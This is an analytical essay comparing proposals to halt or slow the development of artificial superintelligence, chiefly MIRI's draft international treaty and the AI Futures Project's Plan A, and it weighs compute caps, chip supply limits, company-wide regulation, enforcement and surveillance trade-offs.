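*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would set up two bodies. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would make policy by consensus. A technical body would approve training runs, keep the chip register and decide which research to monitor or forbid. Its director could change a compute threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

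Members would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and move it to a declared building. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The 120-day deadline looks very optimistic, since Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips to particular buildings. However, governments can demand records that researchers can't.

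Under the draft, countries that stayed out would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. If a country pursued superintelligence anyway, whether or not it had joined, members would normally try trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and could not annex territory. Other members would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. The draft cites the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as precedents.

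The consensus rule is a serious weakness. A challenge inspection needs the council's unanimous approval, and so, apparently, does a finding that a member has cheated. Either the United States or China could therefore block both when it was under suspicion. The draft partly makes up for this by having the two countries run their own intelligence efforts and by letting any member take Protective Actions without asking the council first. But the council's later review would presumably need consensus too, so a council member could veto any criticism of its own attack.

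The treaty would probably work well against a small country that depends on imported chips. Enforcement between its two main members would depend on what each dared to do to a nuclear-armed rival.

The drafters want every country covered because a narrower halt wouldn't last. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time to reach the current frontier, and nobody knows how much longer it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

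The drafters suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, including:

- a research field with a record, over several years, of solving problems in AI alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend;
- an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models;
- a cautious development project under global monitoring.

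Since amendments need consensus, either country could keep the ban in force after the other thought the conditions had been met. Either could also leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it would remain open to attack if it pursued superintelligence. The drafters admit these exit terms are hard to enforce. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and sanctions did not stop it from building weapons.

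### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a country would need to reach a dangerous capability after deciding to break the agreement. A country with large data centres could start training at once, while one without chips or factories would have to build them first, which the drafters think could take a decade or more.

Colossus 2 could repeat a run the size of Grok 4's in about eight days at half speed. Under the draft treaty's dispute procedure, an accused country has five days to explain itself, then 24 hours to admit inspectors after the council calls for an inspection. Even if the council decided instantly, the country could take six of the eight days before letting inspectors in.

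Grok 4 was not a superintelligence, though, and nobody knows how much compute one would take. If it took 100 times as much as Grok 4, the same site would need about two years, which would leave plenty of time to respond. Better algorithms or a strong existing model to build on would shorten that time.

Governments could lengthen breakout time by destroying chips and closing chip factories, but people would lose the AI services they already use. The drafters chose to keep the chips and rely on monitoring. Gathering the chips in declared buildings also makes them easier to disable, which gives anyone considering a violation some reason to hold back.

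### Plan A's rising ceiling

The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, *AI 2040*, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it.

*Introducing Plan A* describes a sequence in which the two governments first take joint control of new chips, find about 98.5% of existing ones and move them to monitored data centres. In the early 2030s, companies train increasingly capable models under a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of the most brilliant humans and spend several years using those systems for alignment research. They go further only when they are very confident that it is safe.

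| | MIRI draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on AI | 10^24 FLOP for new training, unless the council changes it | A ceiling on capabilities that rises over time |
| Research on better algorithms | Restricted | Slowed, but largely public |
| Chips | Monitored, with a ban on developing better ones | Monitored, with much more computing power each year |
| Final response to cheating | Sabotage or military strikes | Destruction of data centres built under the deal |
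| Intended length | Until it is safe to stop, possibly decades | About ten years |

*Introducing Plan A* gives its proposed agreement a time limit, partly on the expectation that a long one would fail. It cites New START, the nuclear arms treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which the United States left after a few years. It also assumes that a government might hide the missing 1.5% of chips, and estimates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving until a university's computers could train a dangerous model.

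The missing 1.5% would be a much bigger problem for the draft treaty than for Plan A. It comes to about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted. If each matched an H100 and they all worked together at half speed, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in under two hours. Plan A can tolerate them because its monitored projects are supposed to stay far ahead, whereas the draft treaty keeps legal projects from advancing.

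### Lessons from earlier treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and international inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. The treaty probably kept the number of nuclear-armed countries well below what it would otherwise have been. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving. Four failures in half a century is a good record for a treaty that limits how many countries have the bomb, but a ban meant to stop even a single superintelligence would have to prevent every failure.

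Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. But no member has used its right to demand a challenge inspection at short notice. Accusing another government is a serious diplomatic step, and the accuser may have to reveal its intelligence or risk being wrong. The draft treaty allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and governments might leave those unused too. A fixed quota of routine visits, like the 18 a year in the US-Russian treaty, would let inspectors check sites without an accusation.

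The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and its members share information under voluntary measures agreed at review conferences. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining, so a shared belief that biological weapons are wrong wasn't enough to stop a determined government. The convention is the closest precedent for a ban on AI research, because both kinds of research need only small laboratories and leave little physical evidence.

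The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer, is the most encouraging case. It restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, much as the draft treaty would cut off chips to non-members. But CFC manufacturers could sell substitutes, and their industry was small. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, put the CFC market at around $10 billion and roughly guessed that the AI industry was about 30 times larger, which would give it much more money to spend on lobbying against a ban.

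Scher adds that governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI, and that the same improvements make AI both more useful and more dangerous. But a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence that nobody could control would destroy its owner too. Much of the draft treaty's staying power depends on leaders coming to believe this, because they would then have a reason to obey even when they could cheat.

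### How long an agreement could last

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years. The author puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the deal at around 20% and considers breakdown the bigger danger overall.

If the risk of breakdown stayed constant, an agreement with a 50% chance of lasting ten years would have a one-in-eight chance of lasting thirty and about a 3% chance of lasting fifty. The risk might fall as people got used to the rules, as it seems to have done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It might also rise, because the compute needed for a dangerous model would keep falling and the possible reward for cheating would grow.

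A change of government could threaten an agreement. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a formal American treaty needs the Senate's consent. A president could make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president could drop it as easily. Friedman also argues that monitoring can show whether a country is keeping an agreement but can't give it a reason to stay. A deal that let China catch up would have trouble winning support in Washington, and Beijing would see one that preserved a large American lead as containment.

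Plan A is meant to make leaving the deal pointless. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its new ones in Canada. The chips would also need regular permission from the rival country to keep running. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the aim is to make progress reversible, so that if the deal failed, both sides would lose the computing power they had built under it.

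Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that either side would go through with this. If the United States cheated, China would have to either join the race or destroy American data centres, knowing that it would lose its own in return. The fear of retaliation, which discourages attacks in nuclear deterrence, would here discourage the response meant to enforce the deal. The losses would be certain and immediate, while the danger might still seem speculative. Over time the plan would also require destroying chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy. Friedman adds that vulnerable data centres could tempt a nervous government to strike first during a false alarm.

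These are strong objections to Plan A, but much of the first one applies to the draft treaty too. A country that bombed a rival's data centre would risk retaliation against its own, and possibly a war.

### The jump when a ban ends

A ban that collapses could leave the world worse off than no ban at all. In the 2023 debate on pausing AI, critics called this problem "compute overhang". *Pause For Thought* explains that hardware keeps improving during a pause, so when the pause ends, developers can make one large leap instead of several smaller steps. Smaller steps give people a chance to find and fix problems in weaker systems first.

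Forethought calculates how large this effect could be under Plan A. The world's AI computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, about five times faster. A collapse in 2033 would therefore make the explosion about 25 times faster (5²), and a collapse in 2040 about 600 times faster (5⁴). An explosion that would otherwise take a year could take two weeks after a collapse in 2033 and less than a day after one in 2040.

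Unused algorithms can accumulate, just as chips can. Under Plan A, companies would publish new algorithms but could not use the ones that regulators judged too dangerous. A country that left the deal could adopt all the banned algorithms at once.

The draft treaty would leave a smaller stockpile of unused efficiency gains, because it restricts research on algorithms and chips. If efficiency still improved by 50% a year for algorithms and 6% a year for hardware, the rates Rahman assumed under a treaty, the same money would go about 100 times as far after ten years. That is roughly the difference in size between successive early GPT models, so the jump would be large but not unprecedented. If the ban limited only training runs, the jump could be far bigger, because research on algorithms and chips would continue at full speed.

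Any chips made during the ban would add to this. Forethought leans towards stopping the growth of hardware and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software, because it is easier to build data centres later than to persuade people to destroy them. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. A permanent ban avoids the jump only if it never ends, and the longer it lasts before failing, the larger the jump is likely to be.

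### Whether a permanent ban needs a world government

In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that enforcing a pause would need global institutions powerful enough to create a risk of permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argued that an indefinite pause was plausible but would probably do more harm than good. *Pause For Thought* summarises the argument as saying that such a pause would either collapse, releasing the overhang, or require ever harsher international pressure and probably, in the end, a global police state.

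David Manheim replied that most treaties do some good without working perfectly, and that none has led to global tyranny. *Pause For Thought* called worries about a world dictatorship silly, since treaties usually fail because countries don't sign or obey them. It said that people who dislike AI might support a ban on giant training runs, but not one that interfered with their laptops. It also noted that California had blocked a great deal of house building without a police state.

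The MIRI treaty proposal accepts that governments could abuse its powers to track chips and researchers, but considers the alternative worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people could end up in control. To guard against government abuse, the proposal suggests narrow legal powers, multilateral controls and transparency.

These replies work well for a temporary ban on large training runs, which requires governments to watch data centres and chip factories but not homes. They are much weaker for a permanent ban. If people would refuse to give up their laptops, the ban would avoid tyranny only by failing once laptops became powerful enough to break it. The drafters don't want to police ordinary computers either, so they depend on research restrictions to keep laptops from reaching that point.

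Even before then, the draft would give two governments unusual power over other countries. The council could amend the treaty without other members' consent, and a country that objected could lose access to AI chips. That power falls well short of a world government, but smaller countries would have good reason to bargain for a council seat before signing.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

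No treaty limits the compute used to train AI, and neither the American nor the British bill to ban superintelligence has become law. The US restricts Chinese AI mainly through export controls, and the US and Chinese governments are still in dispute over distillation.

Friedman describes official Chinese policy as supporting international cooperation on AI safety while insisting on sovereignty, the right to develop and home-grown technology. Intrusive inspections would fit badly with the last three. American companies and courts might resist them too. Plan A puts its own chance of happening at only 3% to 15%, according to Friedman.

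The two countries have agreed on one narrow limit, a 2024 understanding that restricts AI's control over nuclear weapons. MIRI outlines a gradual path to build on it, starting with a joint declaration on responsible AI and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential services. Friedman would also begin with small steps, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for specific dangers, limited access to declared civilian data centres and, in return, some relief from export controls. None of these steps would stop a training run, but they would let both governments practise checking each other before either had to rely on the results.

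## Is a limit on scaling the only enforceable lever?

Many supporters of a compute cap argue that governments have no real alternative, because they could not enforce any other limit on AI. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Governments can enforce a limit only on something scarce and countable that few people hold.
2. Large training runs need such a thing, namely thousands of AI chips.
3. Plug-ins, scripts, small fine-tuning jobs and ideas do not.
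4. So a limit on scaling is the only limit that governments can enforce.

Caputo (2025) describes another advantage of regulating scaling. As long as bigger pre-training runs drove progress, regulators could use scaling laws to roughly predict what a new run would produce, and they could aim their rules at the few large companies best able to bear the cost. Caputo thinks that period is ending.

The premises show at most that scaling is the only activity on this list that governments can limit, which is a weaker claim than the conclusion. The list leaves out chipmaking, running models for millions of customers, and the companies themselves.

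### What actually depends on scarce hardware

Training runs near the frontier need scarce hardware, and anyone in a hurry needs a site that is very hard to hide. But the draft treaty sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP, and Rahman estimated that the hardware to reach that secretly would cost only about $1.6 million. At that level, the claim that large training runs need scarce hardware no longer holds.

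Other activities need a lot of hardware too. A company that served long, computation-heavy answers to a million customers a day would need tens of thousands of chips, and inspectors could find its data centres as easily as a training site. Some post-training also uses a lot of computation, as Cursor's did. All of these activities depend on a handful of chip factories. If scarcity is what makes a rule enforceable, the natural thing to limit is the supply of chips, which would restrict these other activities as well as training.

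Scripts and small fine-tuning jobs do escape enforcement. Ideas are a less clear case, because they are easy to copy but few people can come up with good ones. Scher counted tens of thousands of such people. A government could watch them, at least until AI systems can do most of the research.

The first premise is the weakest. Governments enforce tax law and workplace safety rules without controlling a scarce material. They inspect businesses and punish the violators they catch, and most businesses comply. If "enforce" means getting most large companies to obey, then governments can enforce many rules on AI. If it means stopping every determined violator, the premise is much closer to the truth, but then a low compute cap can't be enforced either.

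### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in detail for rules that apply to a developer as a whole. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier.

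American law already regulates banks and insurers largely as whole companies, but medicines one product at a time. A drug takes years to develop, and once it has left the factory, the company can rarely do anything that makes it more dangerous. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking, because developers change their models constantly and much of the danger comes from how they run the company. A rule about models would miss a developer that let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or one that hired a saboteur. It might also miss a system made of hundreds of small models, each trained with too little compute to fall under the rule.

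Regulating the company also avoids some awkward questions about counting training compute. Regulators would otherwise have to decide whether repeated work counts twice when a developer restarts a failed training run from an earlier point, and whether all the computing customers use counts as training if a model keeps learning after its release. Ball and Ramakrishnan give a harder example, in which a model above the threshold largely automates the discovery of a new network design, and the developer uses that design to train a second model below the threshold. Regulators would have to decide whether the first model's regulatory status extends to the second, and then to a third. Under a company-wide rule, the developer would have to report major new capabilities in anything it trains or runs.

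A company might split itself into smaller firms to stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan seem right to reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this before, for example by testing whether several firms are under common control. With so few frontier developers, such a split would also be obvious.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are much less confident about what happens if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. Rules for the biggest companies would not reach those models, and they admit they have no very good answer. They write that strict limits on using and possessing powerful models might become necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation, "especially as indefinite measures". They would prefer heavy spending on protecting essential infrastructure.

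A spending trigger would also be a poor substitute for a compute cap. At $2.50 per H100-hour, with chips running at half of full speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million in chip rental. A company could complete seven such runs in a year, or about 700 at the draft treaty's limit, for less than $1 billion. But legislators can make the duties that come with the trigger as strict as they like, up to the site licences and continuous inspections that nuclear power plants face. A cap on training could be one condition of such a licence, so the two approaches can work together.

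Current rules on developers are far milder. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that nearly all the state and international frameworks it examined require security measures such as protecting model weights. Many also require developers to report incidents, within 72 hours in New York. The advocacy group ARI objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be good enough for the risks. A regulator can enforce a duty to publish a safety plan and still have no power over a bad plan. ARI adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

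According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering a stronger version, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Developers could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. The industry could end up writing rules to suit itself. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes another proposal by Ball, in which private bodies licensed by the government would set standards linked to a developer's liability for its customers' misuse. Enforcing liability doesn't require counting chips, but it works only after the harm has happened and only against someone who can pay.

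### How much a cap on training could do by itself

Some people think a cap on training is enough for now. It would affect only a few companies, and officials wouldn't have to decide which research is dangerous. Stopping an academic from thinking up a better network design would be hard, and a rule against it might also stop work on making AI safer. Supporters can also cite evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that the most valuable algorithms have needed scale. If that pattern continues, a cap on training would slow research too. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* similarly suggests that there have been few sudden leaps in design that work with far less than frontier compute.

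This is a good case for a cap that lasts a few years. But OpenAI reportedly improved its models for 18 months without a new base model, so companies could obey a cap on pre-training and still make a lot of progress.

MIRI's researchers think a cap on scaling is necessary but would fail without limits on research, because better algorithms would keep weakening it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they concede that bans are not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology, but make an exception for superintelligence. They believe the full agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that more capable AI or new ways of developing AI could weaken it.

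A ban on AI research would be hard to enforce. The AI Futures Project describes a near-total pause, called Plan S, as an alternative to Plan A. In Plan S, AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress slows at least tenfold. In *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), Bayesian Investor doubts that a taboo would be enough, because the line between legitimate and forbidden research is much less clear in AI than in cloning. Bayesian Investor expects such a slowdown to require "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance", and adds that the AI needed to enforce the ban may appear only shortly before it is too late for a ban to help.

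Other people would leave research mostly alone and restrict the supply of chips. One participant in the online discussion of Plan A guessed that heavy supply restrictions could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if algorithms kept improving. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, an essay from April 2026, goes further and proposes eliminating advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would compensate the companies and buy back undeclared chips, perhaps at well above the market price. The essay argues that governments might have to monitor former industry workers but wouldn't need mass surveillance. Consumers would mainly lose AI itself, since phones and laptops have not improved much lately.

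A shortage of chips has a big advantage over a cap on training because it limits every use of chips, so nobody has to prove whether a chip is training a model, generating attempts for reinforcement learning or running a model for a long time on one question. A shortage would also make a broken agreement less dangerous. Another participant in the Plan A discussion expected that it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train advanced models again.

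But the guess of 15 to 30 years came without a calculation, and it depends on how fast algorithms would improve when chips are scarce:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Total gain after 15 years | Total gain after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 4-fold | 17-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 440-fold | 190,000-fold |
| 3-fold | 14 million-fold | 200 trillion-fold |

At 1.5-fold a year, the rate Rahman assumed under a treaty that also restricted research, a 10,000-chip cluster could do after 15 years what 4.4 million chips do today. To gain 30 years, a chip shortage would have to slow research even more than that. It might, because researchers need chips for their experiments, but that would be a large effect for a rule that leaves research legal.

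According to the essay itself, dismantling the supply chain becomes less effective with time, as chipmaking technology spreads and more chips go uncounted. Freezing hardware also has a safety drawback. Forethought, which leans towards freezing hardware first, accepts that progress through larger models is probably safer than progress through cleverer software. A large model can reason in text that people can read, while developers short of chips may turn to smaller models that reason in internal numbers nobody can follow.

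A more sceptical view is that people like compute limits because compute is easy to measure, whether or not it is a good guide to the danger. A cap might persuade most of the public that AI had paused while capabilities kept growing at, say, 95% of their previous speed. Over ten years, that would delay the technology by six months. The false confidence would do the damage, because governments that thought they had gained ten years might put off other measures. People who hold this view can still support modest limits on how fast training compute grows, as long as nobody mistakes those limits for a solution.

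The 95% figure is an illustration and is probably too high. Companies have recently gone back to spending heavily on bigger base models, which they would be unlikely to do if scale contributed only 5% of their progress. A ban could still create false confidence, but governments could reduce that risk at little cost by testing the best models every year during the ban and publishing how much they had improved.

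### Whether chip controls need a surveillance state

Even an enforceable rule may require too much surveillance. Defenders of chip controls often compare chips to uranium, but uranium can be policed less intrusively. Its two main uses are bombs and electricity, and inspectors can watch the reactors without watching everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips are themselves a general-purpose technology, so checking how people use them means monitoring their private activities.

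One critic, an expert on AI workloads who helped advise the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a way to single out excessively risky computing while preserving privacy for nearly everything else, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. The critic considers export controls and some identity checks justifiable, but argues that severe control over the world's computing would give whoever ran it enormous power, which a government already becoming less democratic could use to stay in charge permanently.

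Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that most of this is ordinary industrial regulation. In the United States, factories and pharmacies that handle the anti-anxiety drug Xanax must already register, accept inspections and protect their stock from theft. Pharmacies also record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can read. These rules annoy doctors and patients and contribute to occasional shortages, but a month's supply still costs only $14, and few people would call them dictatorial. AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer, larger companies make them.

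Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance, and raise prices by perhaps a few percent. He accepts that the ban on new open-weight models and possible taxes on consumer hardware are real drawbacks. He notes that US rules already require several similar checks from chip exporters, and that OpenAI staff already review some alarming conversations with ChatGPT. Plan A would require consumer AI services to keep no such data.

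The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. No inspector can detect danger from a chip's activity, but a compute cap only requires estimating how much training is happening. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes ways to do this without reading anyone's data. Cloud companies could add up each customer's chip-hours and raise an alarm as the total approaches the limit. In one set of tests, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, although nobody has shown that this works when an owner is trying to hide the training. Meters built into chips could count operations directly, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then, a few companies may no longer control chipmaking as tightly as they do now.

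How much inspectors have to see therefore depends mostly on the limit. The owner of a large data centre would have to account for nearly all its computing under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but for much less under a limit of 10^27. Alexander's comparison is convincing for the looser limit, where the government would mainly deal with large companies. The critic has the better argument under the stricter limit, because inspectors would have to see much more private work.

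Alexander contrasts controlled medicines with cocaine, whose prohibition brought police raids and cartels. A high cap is more like the rules for Xanax, because chip owners can still do nearly everything they want. If algorithms improved until a forbidden model needed only a few chips, a permanent ban would start to resemble the prohibition of cocaine, because many people could make a valuable product in private.

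Another question is who would control the off switch. Plan A is meant to spread power, and it forecasts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. Alexander is less optimistic, partly because a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power and drop the rest. Inspections by rival countries would make this harder to hide but might not make it harder to do.

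### The levers compared

A cap on scaling is thus one of several levers that governments could enforce against large organisations. It can stop a dangerous model before anyone has trained it. Only a few of the alternatives can do that, and most of those also depend on control over chips. The durations below are rough judgements, since no government has yet tried to maintain any of these controls on AI for decades.

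| Lever | Who must be watched | What inspectors can detect | How long it might hold | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap near the frontier, such as 10^27 FLOP | Owners of large data centres | Big sites and long training runs | Several years, or longer if algorithms improve slowly | Better algorithms, most post-training, longer reasoning |
| Low training cap, such as 10^24 FLOP | Anyone with more than a few AI chips | Declared clusters and large hidden ones | Already weak against small secret clusters | Runs split across small sites |
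| Limits on chip supply | Chip factories and their suppliers | New factories and missing shipments | Perhaps a decade or more, if all chipmaking countries take part | Chips that people already own |
| Limits on large-scale inference | Cloud companies and large AI services | Heavy use of chips, and large customers | As long as useful models need many chips | Private use on a few chips |
| Company-wide rules | Five to ten American firms, and their foreign equivalents | Safety practices, incidents, staff complaints | As long as frontier AI remains expensive | Small groups and copied models |
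| Control of API access | AI companies and their customers | Suspicious accounts and requests | Often only months, until open-weight models catch up | Models on private machines |
| Ban on publishing new weights | Developers and their staff | Publication, but usually too late to reverse it | As long as training needs monitored chips | Weights that people have already downloaded |
| Limits on research | Tens of thousands of researchers, and eventually AI systems | Declared projects, and secret ones if someone talks | Uncertain, and shorter once AI does most research | Small experiments |
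| Ban on scripts and small fine-tuning jobs | Anyone with a computer | Commercial products and public downloads | Fails from the start for private use | Nearly all private copies |
| Liability for harm | Companies and people with assets | Harm, once it has happened | Indefinitely | Anonymous users, and disasters too large to compensate |
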